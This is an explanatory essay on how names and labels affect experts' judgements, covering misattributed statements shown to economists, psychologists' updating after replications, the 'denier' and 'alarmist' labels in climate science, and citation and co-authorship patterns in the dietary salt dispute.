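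For each statement, the researchers randomly showed each economist the name of a mainstream source, the name of someone further from the mainstream, or no name. Some participants, for example, saw a passage from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* attributed to Karl Marx. In case participants did not recognise a name, the researchers added the person's discipline, employer and a book title, such as *Rethinking Marxism*. Fewer than a dozen people wrote to say they had noticed a false attribution.

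The average rating was 3.6 with a mainstream name and 0.26 points lower, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a less mainstream one. Javdani and Chang also estimated how the change affected each possible answer. Their figures imply roughly the following distribution.

| Response | Mainstream name | Less mainstream name |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 21% | 15% |
| Agree | 40% | 36% |
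| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| Disagree | 17% | 22% |
| Strongly disagree | 5% | 7% |

About 61% of participants agreed with a typical statement when it was attributed to a mainstream name, and 52% when it was attributed to a less mainstream one. The effect appeared for 12 of the 15 statements. Javdani and Chang suggest that the two names used for each of the other three were too close ideologically to provoke a reaction. That could be true of Dani Rodrik and Paul Krugman, but it is hard to believe of Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud. Javdani and Chang themselves elsewhere include the third pair, Irving Fisher and John Kenneth Galbraith, among those that any knowledgeable economist could tell apart.

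At the end of the survey, 82% of the economists said a claim should be rejected only on its substance. Another 18% said the author's views mattered too, and 0.5% would go by the author's views alone. Yet the economists who said only substance should count reacted to the names about as strongly as those who said both mattered. Researchers are therefore unlikely to learn much about whether labels influence experts by asking them.

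### A bonus for famous names or a penalty for outsiders?

Removing the name lowered agreement by 0.41 points, more than changing it did. This happened for all 15 statements. Economists agreed more with a statement attributed to Marx or another outsider than with the same kind of statement with no name attached. On average, the effect of changing the name seems to come more from mainstream names raising agreement than from other names lowering it.

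The comparison with anonymous statements is not quite fair, however. Economists in the anonymous group saw no names on any statement, and Javdani and Chang told them that the names were missing so that they would judge the content alone. This instruction may have made them more critical. Macroeconomists were also an exception, because a less mainstream name does appear to have counted against a statement for them. They marked statements down by about a third of a standard deviation when the name was less mainstream, but by only a fifth when there was no name.

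Javdani and Chang distinguish two biases that could produce these results: authority bias, the tendency to give eminent people extra credit whatever one's own opinions, and ideological bias, the tendency to give extra credit to sources likely to confirm those opinions. Economists could also have been updating without bias, if mainstream sources really are more credible. The researchers tested this explanation in three ways.

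They first looked at how confident the economists were in their ratings. They argued that a more credible source should make readers surer of their judgement, but changing or removing the names had no effect on confidence. They then compared specialists in the subject of a statement with other economists. Specialists know more about the subject and should need the name less, yet they reacted to the names as much as the other economists did.

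The third test, which Javdani and Chang consider perhaps the most important, compared economists with different politics. The less mainstream sources tended to be further to the left. Switching to them lowered agreement by about 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. The effect of removing the names was similar across the political spectrum. Javdani and Chang therefore attribute the effect of switching names mainly to ideology, and the effect of removing them mainly to deference to authority.

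### Could the economists have been reasoning well?

The political pattern is hard to explain if everyone agrees on which sources are credible. But economists with different politics may honestly disagree about that, and they would then reach different conclusions by applying Bayes' theorem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection to experiments on party endorsements also applies here, because a name can affect how reliable people think a source is as well as what they want to believe.

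The choice of statements makes this explanation more plausible. Most of them criticised some aspect of mainstream economics, because Javdani and Chang expected criticism to provoke stronger ideological reactions. Criticism is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who might have preferred not to make it. Suppose a mainstream economist has a 30% chance of making a particular criticism if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false, while a habitual critic has a 90% chance if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3 for the mainstream economist and 1.5 for the critic. A reader who initially gave the criticism a 50% chance of being true should move to 75% on hearing it from the mainstream economist, but only to 60% on hearing it from the critic.

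Readers on the right might be more inclined than those on the left to think that heterodox economists would attack the mainstream whatever the facts. That alone would produce a larger effect among readers on the right. It would not explain why anonymous statements did worst, since a statement that could have come from either kind of economist should fall in between. Deference to famous names, or the instruction to judge only the content, seems to explain that better.

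Repeating the experiment with statements that defended mainstream economics could help separate these possibilities. If economists were allowing for each source's leanings, they should find a defence of free markets more convincing from a Marxist than from a mainstream economist. They should find it less convincing if they were simply giving less credit to outsiders.

A name can also change how readers interpret a statement. Javdani and Chang chose dense, many-sided statements because they thought bias would be easier to hide in complicated arguments. One asserted that all economic discourse, including mathematics, is "rhetoric". Readers have to guess how far the author means to take this, and may reasonably guess differently for a mainstream theorist than for a radical critic. Economists shown different names would then have been judging slightly different claims.

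In one case, the names mattered less to readers who had personal experience of the subject. A statement by Carmen Reinhart, a Harvard economist, described the obstacles women face in economics. Attributing it instead to Diane Elson, a left-wing economist and sociologist, made almost no difference to women's agreement but lowered men's by 0.175 points. Javdani and Chang suggest that the women put ideology aside because the issue affected them personally. The women may also have known more about it first-hand and so relied less on the name. Specialists were as influenced by the names as other economists, which is some evidence against this second explanation, but doing research in an area is a crude measure of how much someone knows about a particular claim.

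By a rough estimate, 15% of the economists invited took part, and they had little reason to think hard about their answers. Javdani and Chang found no sign that those shown a mainstream name had skimmed the text, since they spent as long on the survey as those shown less mainstream names. The experiment is good evidence that names affect how economists judge contested claims about their own subject, but weaker evidence that ideology is the reason.

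### Professional training and prior belief

The judges studied by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues seem to have done better than the economists, showing no detectable cultural bias on legal problems. This does not prove that legal training protects better against bias, because the two experiments differed in many ways. The economists were judging criticisms of their own methods, and they disagreed widely on most of the statements even when the names were the same. Ongoing disputes over risk look more like the economists' task than the judges'.

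Scientists can be lenient towards evidence that suits them even when no label is involved. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reviews earlier research on this. Koehler (1993) found that scientists rated studies as better when the results supported their existing views, and other researchers found that scientists were more critical of manuscripts and abstracts whose findings they disliked.

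This kind of leniency is easy to mistake for a label effect. A climatologist who gives a poor rating to a study by an "alarmist" may be reacting to an implausible result rather than the author's reputation. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) make a related criticism, that the existing evidence for identity-protective cognition had not accounted for partisans differing in their prior beliefs as well as their party. Experts in rival camps also differ in both their prior beliefs and their allegiances. Javdani and Chang avoided the problem by keeping the claim the same and changing only its supposed author.

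### Psychologists and the results of replications

Neither the sea-ice experiment nor the one on economists shows how much experts change their minds when new data arrive in their own field. Psychology provided an unusual opportunity to find out in the 2010s, when large groups of laboratories repeated well-known experiments to see whether the results would hold up. Three of these projects, Many Labs 1 to 3, replicated 55% of 51 prominent findings, by McDiarmid's count. The studies had large samples and plans registered in advance, so their results gave psychologists good reason to revise their beliefs.

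McDiarmid and colleagues recorded the beliefs of 1,096 psychologists before and after replication results were available. The psychologists first read summaries of the original studies. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning greater than a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen group also read how the replication would work and predicted how various results would change their confidence. Between 12 and 18 months later, all the psychologists read the replication results and gave their estimates again.

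The researchers compared these changes with a Bayesian model that combined each person's original beliefs with the replication data. The psychologists' beliefs moved in the right direction, and by about as much as they had predicted, but by less than the model implied. This was true whether the new evidence should have made them more or less confident in an effect.

The researchers found no evidence that psychologists with more invested in a finding updated their beliefs less, as would be expected if loyalty to the finding had made them resist changing their minds. They also found no evidence that psychologists became more critical of a replication's methods when this would protect an existing belief. Lack of expertise did not appear to reduce updating either. Psychologists who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more.

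There are more ordinary explanations for the shortfall. The model's answer is correct only for someone who trusts the replications, and a psychologist might reasonably think that a replication had changed an important detail of the original procedure. Many psychologists would also have known of evidence for an effect besides the original study, so one replication should have moved them less than the model implied. People also tend to give too much weight to whatever they learned first, even when they don't care about the answer.

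Psychologists may also lack a good method for combining results. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) reports two studies in which only about 2% of participants used Bayesian inference to interpret a set of replications. Many came closer to counting the statistically significant results, and overestimated the support for a theory if at least one was significant. A researcher who reasons this way will be slow to abandon a theory after mixed results, even if they don't belong to any camp.

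In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons (2019) designed a closer test with scientists who were running replications. The scientists stated their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing all the other laboratories' results. These measurements can show whether scientists give too much weight to their own data compared with other people's. In a field with rival camps, the same method could show whether scientists respond less to results from the opposing camp.

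### How far the results apply to risk experts

The sea-ice experiment is the least informative about experts. A climate scientist would already know that one year's rise does not reverse a 30-year decline, so specialists would rarely make the mistake that the political cues may have preserved. The experiment may be more relevant to officials and journalists, who often have to interpret a graph from a field they don't know well while hearing which party likes it.

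The economists are a better guide because they were professionals judging claims about their own field, and specialist knowledge did not make them less susceptible. But they were reacting to short statements of opinion, with no data to examine. Risk experts make similar judgements when they skim an abstract, comment on a rival's article for a journalist or decide which papers to read. A name or label could easily influence them then. It may matter less when they referee a paper and can examine its methods, although the conclusions still influenced Koehler's scientists when they rated the quality of studies.

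A label such as "alarmist" also carries less information than a person's name. Specialists usually know a rival's work and can judge it themselves, but someone from a neighbouring field may know only which camp the rival belongs to, and so rely more on the label. If so, labels would most influence the people who sit alongside specialists on advisory committees and funding panels.

The psychologists updated too little on good evidence, even though the evidence carried no camp's name and the researchers found no sign of personal loyalty. So if toxicologists or epidemiologists in a bitter dispute also update less than Bayes' theorem requires, their camps may not be the reason. To show that a label is responsible, researchers would have to find that experts update even less when they see the label than when they don't.

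None of these experiments directly measured how labels affect the way experts update their beliefs. To do that, researchers would have to combine the two approaches. They would ask risk experts for their credence in a claim, give them a new study with a randomly chosen description of its authors, and then ask for their credence again. The study would have to be unfamiliar, which is difficult in a small field where people recognise one another's work. There may also be too few experts. Javdani and Chang calculated that they needed about 800 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on a single statement. By the same calculation, detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, like the average one among their economists, would require nearly 300 in each group. Many risk controversies don't have that many specialists willing to answer a survey, so researchers would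 need to ask each of them about several studies or accept that they could detect only large effects.

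## What did "denier" and "alarmist" do to climate science?

Both sides of the global warming argument have been labeling each other since the late 1980s. They have also left petitions, forecasts that anyone can now compare with later measurements, and one public promise to accept a result. This evidence concerns real scientists and their own subject, though none of it comes from an experiment.

### Where the names came from

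One of the first labels, "greenhouse sceptic", was fairly polite. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* (Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren, 2015) traces it to the United States in 1989, when the journal *Science* ran an article titled "Greenhouse skeptic out in the cold" about the meteorologist Richard Lindzen. The phrase caught on mainly in Australia, where it appeared in 158 newspaper articles up to 2013. Journalists and climate scientists often used it as a criticism, but many critics of climate science adopted it because a sceptic sounds like someone who checks the evidence instead of trusting authority.

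Some critics compared climate science to a cult. In a 1989 book, John Daly, a self-taught Australian sceptic, called climate scientists "False Prophets". The next year, the organisers of a scientific congress refused to let him present a paper. A senior researcher at Australia's national science agency explained, "He's not a scientist." Sceptics complained of gagging.

"Alarmist" accuses a scientist of exaggerating danger. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) gives examples going back to 1989 and notes that the accusers often allege a motive, such as a wish for media attention or research money. "Denier" is a harsher word. According to Jaspal and colleagues, it presents someone as knowing the truth and refusing to accept it, and many people also associate it with Holocaust denial.

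Nobody seems sure how "denier" spread. The Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*, which opposes the word, suggests that advocates and journalists coined it and like-minded scholars then adopted it, after which journalists could defend it as an established academic term. This account is one observer's impression from years of following the literature, not a count of who used the word when.

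### Do the names turn a debate into a fight?

In their 2015 review, *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman cover "sceptic", "alarmist", "denier" and "contrarian", along with the finer categories that academics have devised to replace them. In a summary for The Conversation, they argue that the names are insulting and identify only the extremes, which encourages each group to close ranks. Even "lukewarmer", a name for people who expect only mild warming, arguably belongs at the sceptical end. Howarth and Sharman also think that a single word hides people's different reasons for their opinions.

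One argument is that these labels keep people from changing their minds. Someone who has labelled an opponent a "warmist" no longer feels the need to find out what that opponent thinks, or whether that view has changed. The labelled person may also become less responsive to new information.

The claim that "denier" and "alarmist" affected climate science rests on argument rather than measurement. Cambridge Network's *Lose the labels in climate change debate* reports that Howarth and Sharman examined academic articles and selected online writing. Such a review can show how people use the labels, but not how a climatologist would have reacted to the same study without them. Howarth and Sharman also mention evidence that the public becomes less certain about climate change when it perceives widespread disagreement among scientists. That evidence concerns laypeople, and labels are only one possible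 source of the perceived disagreement. In *Climate change labels confuse the debate* (Energy Live News, 2015), Howarth makes the more modest claim that labels "produce the perception the debate is polarised".

Labels sometimes spread beyond the question they were supposed to be about. The Breakthrough Institute describes how the blogger Joe Romm placed Joe Nocera, a *New York Times* columnist, among the "climate ignorati" after Nocera argued that the economic benefits of an oil pipeline outweighed its environmental risks. Nocera replied that he took climate change seriously, and Romm accused him of being disingenuous. Yet two people with identical views of the science could easily disagree about the pipeline.

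### The "convinced" and the "unconvinced"

*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tried to sort 1,372 researchers by their public statements. It counted researchers as "convinced by the evidence" if they had signed one of four statements supporting action on climate change, or had contributed to the physical-science volume of the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It counted them as "unconvinced" if they had signed statements or petitions expressing doubt about human-caused warming. Only three people fell into both groups, two of them because they had signed something they did not support.

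The researchers then compared the two groups' standing. They kept only people with at least 20 climate publications, which left a little over 900, according to a Stanford University press release, *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis* (2010). The convinced group had published about twice as much on average. Their four most-cited papers also had about 64% more citations, according to figures quoted in Hot Air's *Study* (2010). Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reported that 97–98% of the most active researchers supported the IPCC's main conclusions.

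The paper used "skeptic" and "contrarian" in its introduction and conclusion, and listed "climate denier" among its key terms. In a letter to the journal, *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?* (2010), Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected to these words and warned that using them indiscriminately would "further polarize views on climate change".

In *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) called this a semantic objection. They pointed out that they had used only "convinced" and "unconvinced" in their methods and results, and that "denialism" was an established concept in the literature. But they agreed that calling the whole unconvinced group "contrarians" might polarise the debate, and said they preferred a category that assumed nothing about anyone's funding or motives. Both sides therefore accepted that a bad label could do harm, though their study could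 not test whether it does.

Neutral names did not solve every problem. One scientist complained that Anderegg and colleagues had misclassified him because of a statement he signed in 1992. They replied that moving him would only strengthen their result, because the number of unconvinced scientists among the 50 leading researchers would fall from one to zero. That is a good answer for comparing credentials, but a list built from signatures between 1992 and 2009 cannot record a change of mind. A sceptic who had been quietly persuaded by new evidence by 2005 would still appear as unconvinced.

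Other critics suspected that journals were suppressing sceptical research, which would make publication counts a poor measure of expertise. The authors replied that nobody had produced data to support this. They also pointed to a sample of the unconvinced in which 30% had no documented doctorate in the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of publishing climate scientists. This difference in training makes it unlikely that suppression explains the whole gap. Citations are a less reliable measure than training, because if scientists cite their own camp more than the other, a small camp will collect fewer citations even when its work is equally good.

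Later researchers have had the same trouble with labels. A 2019 comparison, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, found that 224 "contrarians" had published 3,367 articles between them, while 224 climate scientists had published 12,665. Part of that gap came from the selection method, because the scientists were the most-cited in the field. A 2020 *Addendum* explained that the researchers had chosen "contrarian" because they did not consider it negatively charged. O'Neill and Boykoff had earlier included the same word in their warning.

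### The fear of being called an alarmist

A label can also influence the person who wants to avoid it. In 2015 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and four colleagues argued that attacks from outside climate science had changed how climate scientists discuss their own work. They call this "seepage". It occurs when scientists adopt language or assumptions from outside their community, or from a few dissenters within it, and depart from their usual practice without a good scientific reason. Lewandowsky, in *Seepage*, describes three psychological mechanisms that could produce it:

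- Stereotype threat is people's reaction to being reminded of an unflattering stereotype about their group. A climatologist who keeps hearing that climatologists are alarmists may play down a danger to avoid confirming it.
- Pluralistic ignorance arises when a vocal minority gets so much attention that the majority mistakenly believes it is outnumbered. Scientists who think the IPCC has been too cautious may keep quiet because they assume that few colleagues agree.
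- The third-person effect is the belief that persuasion works on other people more than on oneself. A scientist who spends years rebutting an argument may not notice its influence.

Psychologists had documented all three elsewhere. Lewandowsky and colleagues used the supposed "pause" in global warming to show them at work in climate science. Temperatures rose more slowly for some years after 1998. That year was exceptionally hot, so a trend line that starts there looks flatter than one that starts a little earlier or later. Sceptical bloggers announced that warming had stopped, and scientists responded with dozens of papers. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, Lewandowsky's team examined more than 40 of them, and all concluded that the slowdown was temporary. Many still called it a "pause" or "hiatus". Scientists had made no comparable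 effort to explain the unusually fast warming in the 15 years up to 2007.

Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, disagreed. Lewandowsky's reply in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* quotes Betts, who pointed out that scientists had studied short-term variability long before the pause. Betts said rapid warming after 1992 had not puzzled anyone, because the cooling effect of the Mount Pinatubo eruption was wearing off. He also doubted that any climate scientist had thought the slowdown threatened the basic theory.

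Lewandowsky answered that Pinatubo could not account for all of the 15-year periods in question. He also quoted papers that introduced the slowdown as a puzzle, one of which described it as "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming". The wording is strong, but scientists often begin a paper by making its problem sound as serious as possible. Lewandowsky agreed with Betts that governments had become more interested in forecasts for the coming decade. That interest would have drawn researchers to the slowdown even if nobody had ever called them alarmists, and so would an ordinary wish to correct a popular mistake.

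The pause is therefore weak evidence about fear of a label, and better evidence that critics can influence which questions scientists study and what they call them. Lewandowsky himself concluded, in the press release *How climate science denial affects the scientific community* (2015), that pressure from contrarians had contributed "at least to some degree". Some scientists do report the fear directly. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky that attacks on his public statements probably made him "water down what I say". This describes a change in his statements and doesn't show that his beliefs changed.

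### Erring on the side of least drama

If scientists routinely soften their warnings, their forecasts should turn out too mild. Brysse and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared IPCC forecasts with what later happened.

| IPCC forecast | Compared with later measurements |
|---|---|
| Temperature, 1990 report | Too high |
| Temperature, next three reports taken together | About right |
| Sea-level rise, 1990 report | Too high |
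| Sea-level rise, 1995 and 2001 reports | Too low |
| Loss of Arctic summer sea ice, 2007 report | Too low |

Some of the misses were large. The 2001 report forecast that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

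Brysse and colleagues consider fear of the word "alarmist" only part of the reason. The IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, so harsh US climate politics cannot explain the whole pattern. They put more weight on the values scientists learn in training, such as restraint and dispassion, which already favour the caution that outside attacks encourage.

Interviews and case histories suggest that public attacks have made some scientists more cautious about what they report. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases without "a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC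 reports, thought that the vilification of the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more careful.

The ice sheets are a harder case to interpret. When the IPCC was writing its 2007 report, satellites and other instruments had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the available models predicted. The IPCC decided not to forecast how the flow of ice might speed up, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Several scientists soon produced estimates of up to 2 metres. The decision looks timid in retrospect, but several of the report's authors defended it as the best possible judgement at the time. Much of the research behind the higher figures had not yet passed peer review, and a rule against using such research would have led to the same range whether or not anyone feared being called an alarmist.

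Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few studies to work with, and that forecasts may lag behind a system that changes abruptly. Some scientists also dispute the broader claim that their field has underestimated the problem. In *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, a Science Feedback review, Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that climate projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The table supports Berg on temperature, but the case that scientists have been too cautious depends mostly on ice and the sea.

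The timing of the forecast errors also doesn't establish whether attacks frightened scientists into making lower forecasts. The 1990 forecasts were too high and later sea-level forecasts were too low, which would fit that explanation, but the 1995 forecast, made before the campaign against Santer, was already too low.

In the interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, the scientists' own best guesses were worse than the ones they published. If so, the evidence had changed the scientists' minds, but readers of the report did not learn this.

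A reader who expects exaggeration may discount an estimate that a scientist has already understated. Suppose a glaciologist's best estimate of sea-level rise is 90 centimetres, but the glaciologist publishes 60 to avoid sounding alarmist. An official who has heard that alarmists inflate their figures by half corrects for this and plans for 40. The two adjustments, one made from fear of the label and the other from belief in it, cut the estimate by more than half, though nobody has found anything wrong with the data.

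### Two sceptics and one temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was a longtime critic of climate research. He suspected that earlier teams had measured global warming badly. His reasons were that cities are warmer than the countryside, many weather stations stand near buildings or car parks, and the teams had used only some of the available stations and adjusted their readings. Muller set up the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project to start again. Its biggest private backer was a foundation belonging to the oil billionaire Charles Koch, which gave $150,000, according to WVU Law's *Berkeley Panel Concludes that Global Warming Is "Real"* (2011).

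Anthony Watts, a meteorologist who ran the sceptical blog *Watts Up With That?*, had organised volunteers to inspect American weather stations. He visited Muller's team and gave them his data. Skeptical Science's *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST* quotes his post of 6 March 2011, in which he promised to accept "whatever result they produce", even if it showed he had been mistaken.

His confidence lasted less than a month. At the end of March, Muller told a committee of the US Congress that Watts was right about the poor quality of the stations. But Salon's *How to make climate skeptics angry* (2011) reported that the team's "preliminary answer" to whether the stations had exaggerated global warming was no. In October the team released four papers, which found that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the mid-1950s, closely matching the earlier records.

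Watts called the paper on station quality "fatally flawed". Thorne reports Watts's reasons in *Independent Scientists Publish Pre-Peer Review Findings, Say "Global Warming is Real"*. Watts objected that the team had analysed 60 years of data, while his work covered 30, and that it had announced its results before peer review. He also argued that sceptics had never denied that the world was warming and disputed only how much and why.

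Some of these reasons are better than others. Watts did not make up the last one afterwards, since Grist quotes him saying much the same while the project was still under way. Berkeley Earth had not yet studied the causes of warming, and said so. However, Watts's main reason for doubting the amount of warming was faulty stations, and the project had addressed that. His complaint about peer review was reasonable, but Carbon Brief's *The BEST is yet to come* notes that he released a draft paper of his own in 2012. The mismatch in dates was a proper scientific objection, though it would have been stronger if Watts had named the right period in March.

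Muller (2012) wrote "Call me a converted skeptic" in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, published in the *New York Times* on 28 July. He explained that his team had tested each of his doubts by repeating the analysis with rural stations only, comparing good stations with poor ones, using nearly all the available data and automating the adjustments, and that they still found warming. They then compared the temperature curve with solar activity, world population, simple mathematical functions and carbon dioxide, which fitted best by far. Muller concluded that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

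Muller may have shifted his view too far here. He admitted that a good fit does not prove causation, yet his conclusion was stronger than the IPCC's in 2007. Judith Curry, a climate scientist on the project, had praised its work in 2011 but distanced herself from the new paper. Carbon Brief reported that William Connolley, a former climate scientist, also complained that the project had done none of the usual work on causes.

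Climate scientists learned little from the original result. RealClimate (2011), a blog they run, compared it to the discovery that the sun rises at dawn. Other teams had been reporting the same warming for years, and Muller believed it only when his own team found it, so he is a poor example of someone persuaded by the other camp. Most people who distrust a finding have neither the money nor the skill to check it themselves, as he did with the help of about a dozen scientists.

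Both men were known as sceptics, so the label cannot explain why one changed his mind and the other did not. Muller had founded and led the project, so he knew what had gone into the analysis. Watts was reading other people's work, and had spent years telling a large audience that the stations were unreliable. Any of these differences might have mattered, or the two might have started with different credences. Their story shows that a declared sceptic can change his mind in public, and that someone who promises to accept a result may still reject it, but not how often either happens. People remember the story partly because Muller's conversion was so unexpected.

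### When is "denier" the right word?

The press made Muller's change of mind sound more dramatic than it was. He called himself a former sceptic, but the headline in The Christian Science Monitor was *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong*. Many people who defend the term "denier" would call this a misuse, because Muller followed the evidence, as a sceptic should.

People who defend the term "denier" start by objecting to "sceptic". *Climate skeptic or climate denier?* (Ellerton, 2019) points out that sceptics have a right to ask questions but also an obligation to accept well-supported answers, so someone who ignores every answer is not a sceptic. The New York Times reported that the physicist Mark Boslough made a similar complaint in a public letter that called on the media to stop using "climate skeptic". *Counteracting climate denial*, a recent review of ways to respond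 to denial, keeps the word "denial" for the same reason, while acknowledging that others consider it polarising.

A neutral name can mislead too. If 97% of active researchers hold one view, calling the two sides "believers" and "sceptics" makes the dispute sound like an even contest between faith and doubt. A reader who knows nothing else about the subject will update in the wrong direction. This is a good reason to describe the balance of evidence accurately, and to identify an organised campaign against established findings as such.

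The argument for using "denier" is weaker when the word is applied to individual scientists. Calling someone a denier is a claim about their state of mind, which a petition or a published paper rarely reveals. The word has also come to cover very different opinions. Ellerton would apply it even to people who accept climate science but care only about profiting from the crisis. *Counteracting climate denial* describes "interpretive" denial, in which people agree that the climate is changing but not that this is a crisis. A November 2025 article, *Foundations of climate change denial*, discusses a study of 255,499 documents from think tanks and blogs. The study's list of contrarian claims runs from "global warming is not happening" to "Climate solutions won't work". Such a list is useful for tracking what campaigners say, but a scientist who doubts that a carbon tax will work has not rejected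 any finding about the atmosphere.

Muller would be hard to place on that list. In the same article in which he blamed humans for almost all of the warming, he said that no one could attribute Hurricane Katrina to it and that the Himalayan glaciers would not melt by 2035. The 2035 forecast came from the IPCC's 2007 report and was a mistake. A colleague who stopped reading because of the label "denier" would have missed this correct objection.

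## Did opposed camps in the salt dispute cite and work with each other?

The two sides in the dispute over dietary salt have published so much that researchers could count how often each cites the other. They disagree about whether cutting salt across a whole population would reduce heart disease and death. Supporters of salt reduction point out that sodium, which people eat mostly as salt, raises blood pressure, and that high blood pressure leads to heart attacks and strokes. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that adults eat less than 2 grams of sodium a day, or about 5 grams of salt, roughly half of what people in most Western countries eat. Opponents think the risk follows a J-shaped or U-shaped curve, rising at low intakes as well as high ones, so a target this low could do harm.

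### Who cited whom

Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, searched for everything published on whether sodium affects cardiovascular disease or death. They found 269 reports from 1978 to 2014, including original studies, systematic reviews, guidelines, and many comments and letters. Two of the researchers judged that 54% of the reports supported the claim that population-wide salt reduction prevents disease or death, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive.

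These reports cited one another 2,156 times. To test for homophily, or favouring one's own camp, the researchers modelled whether one report would cite another, adjusting for the type of report cited and for differences in publication date and journal prestige. Reports with the same conclusion were more likely to cite each other, with an odds ratio of 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.65).

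The paper describes this as being "1.51 times more likely", but an odds ratio multiplies the odds of a citation, not its probability. The model's baseline probability of a citation is 15%, so the calculation is:

baseline odds = 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176

odds when the conclusions match = 0.176 × 1.51 = 0.266

probability when the conclusions match = 0.266 / 1.266 = 21%

Agreement therefore raised the chance of a citation from 15% to about 21%. Only about 6% of all possible pairs of reports were linked by a citation, and the same odds ratio would raise that figure to about 9%.

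The citation bias is real but fairly modest. Whether a report contained original data affected its chance of being cited far more than which side it was on, since the odds of citing a primary study were almost ten times the odds of citing a comment or letter. Reports on each side also received similar numbers of citations. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Science on Salt Is Polarized, Study Finds*, Johns describes "two almost distinct bodies of scholarship", which is a stronger claim than the citation figures justify.

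Some of the bias may come from scientists citing themselves. On each side, roughly a quarter of the authors wrote three-quarters of the reports, and the model did not separate self-citations from others. An author who keeps reaching the same conclusion and citing their own papers will look biased toward their own side even if they ignored no one. On the other hand, the researchers did not record whether citations were favorable or critical. If many of the citations between camps were critical, the two sides were further apart than the odds ratio suggests.

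### Who worked with whom

The separation looks much greater in co-authorship. Trinquart and colleagues placed each of the 643 authors in a supportive, contradictory or inconclusive group according to the reports they had signed. They then calculated an index of homophily:

index = (collaborations between groups − collaborations within groups) / all collaborations

The index is −1 if all collaborations are within groups and +1 if all are between groups. It was −0.67, so about 83% of collaborations were within a group. If authors had chosen their partners at random, groups of these sizes would have produced about 39% and an index of +0.22.

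However, this figure exaggerates the division. Two people who co-write a report share its conclusion, so if neither has written anything else, they automatically fall into the same group. The researchers say they examined authors who had co-written at least two reports, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two people who always write together will still match. Scientists also tend to work with colleagues in their own department or on their own long-running study, who would probably reach similar conclusions even without a dispute over salt.

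### Reviews that chose different studies

Systematic reviews are meant to prevent this kind of selection by gathering all the relevant evidence according to stated rules. Ten such reviews of sodium and health used 48 primary studies in total, but if one review included a study, the chance that another would also include it was only 27%. For randomised trials, usually considered the best evidence, the chance was 15%.

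Reviews also tended to include studies that agreed with their own conclusions.

| Conclusion of the study | Chance of inclusion in a review that agreed | Chance of inclusion in another review |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 44% | 23% |
| Contradictory | 42% | 14% |
| Inconclusive | 90% | 5% |

This table would show the same pattern whether reviewers picked the studies they liked or honestly followed different selection rules, because a review that includes mostly supportive studies ought to reach a supportive conclusion. Some of the studies covered the general population, for example, while others covered patients with heart failure, who may respond differently to a low-salt diet. Trinquart and colleagues think the disagreement was too great for differences in selection criteria to explain. Either way, an official who read only one of these reviews would have seen at most about half of the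 eligible studies.

### Were the guidelines ahead of the evidence?

Based on the counts in Trinquart and colleagues' paper, support was 54% overall but differed greatly between types of report.

| Type of report | Number | Supportive | Contradictory | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary studies | 68 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Systematic reviews | 14 | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| Guidelines | 11 | 73% | 0% | 27% |
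| Comments, letters and narrative reviews | 176 | 60% | 29% | 11% |

More of the primary studies contradicted the case for salt reduction than supported it, yet most of the guidelines and commentary supported it. In *Accepting what we don't know will lead to progress*, one of three commentaries published with the analysis, O'Donnell, Mente and Yusuf call this pattern "more revealing" than the totals. They blame the controversy partly on pressure to promote public health measures before the key data exist.

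The table is weaker support for that view than it looks. Trinquart and colleagues counted only studies of disease and death, which left out trials that measured blood pressure alone. Those trials are a large part of the case for salt reduction, and the guideline writers could reasonably consider them. A simple count also gives a small study with poor measurements the same weight as a large, careful one.

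### "Described but not explained"

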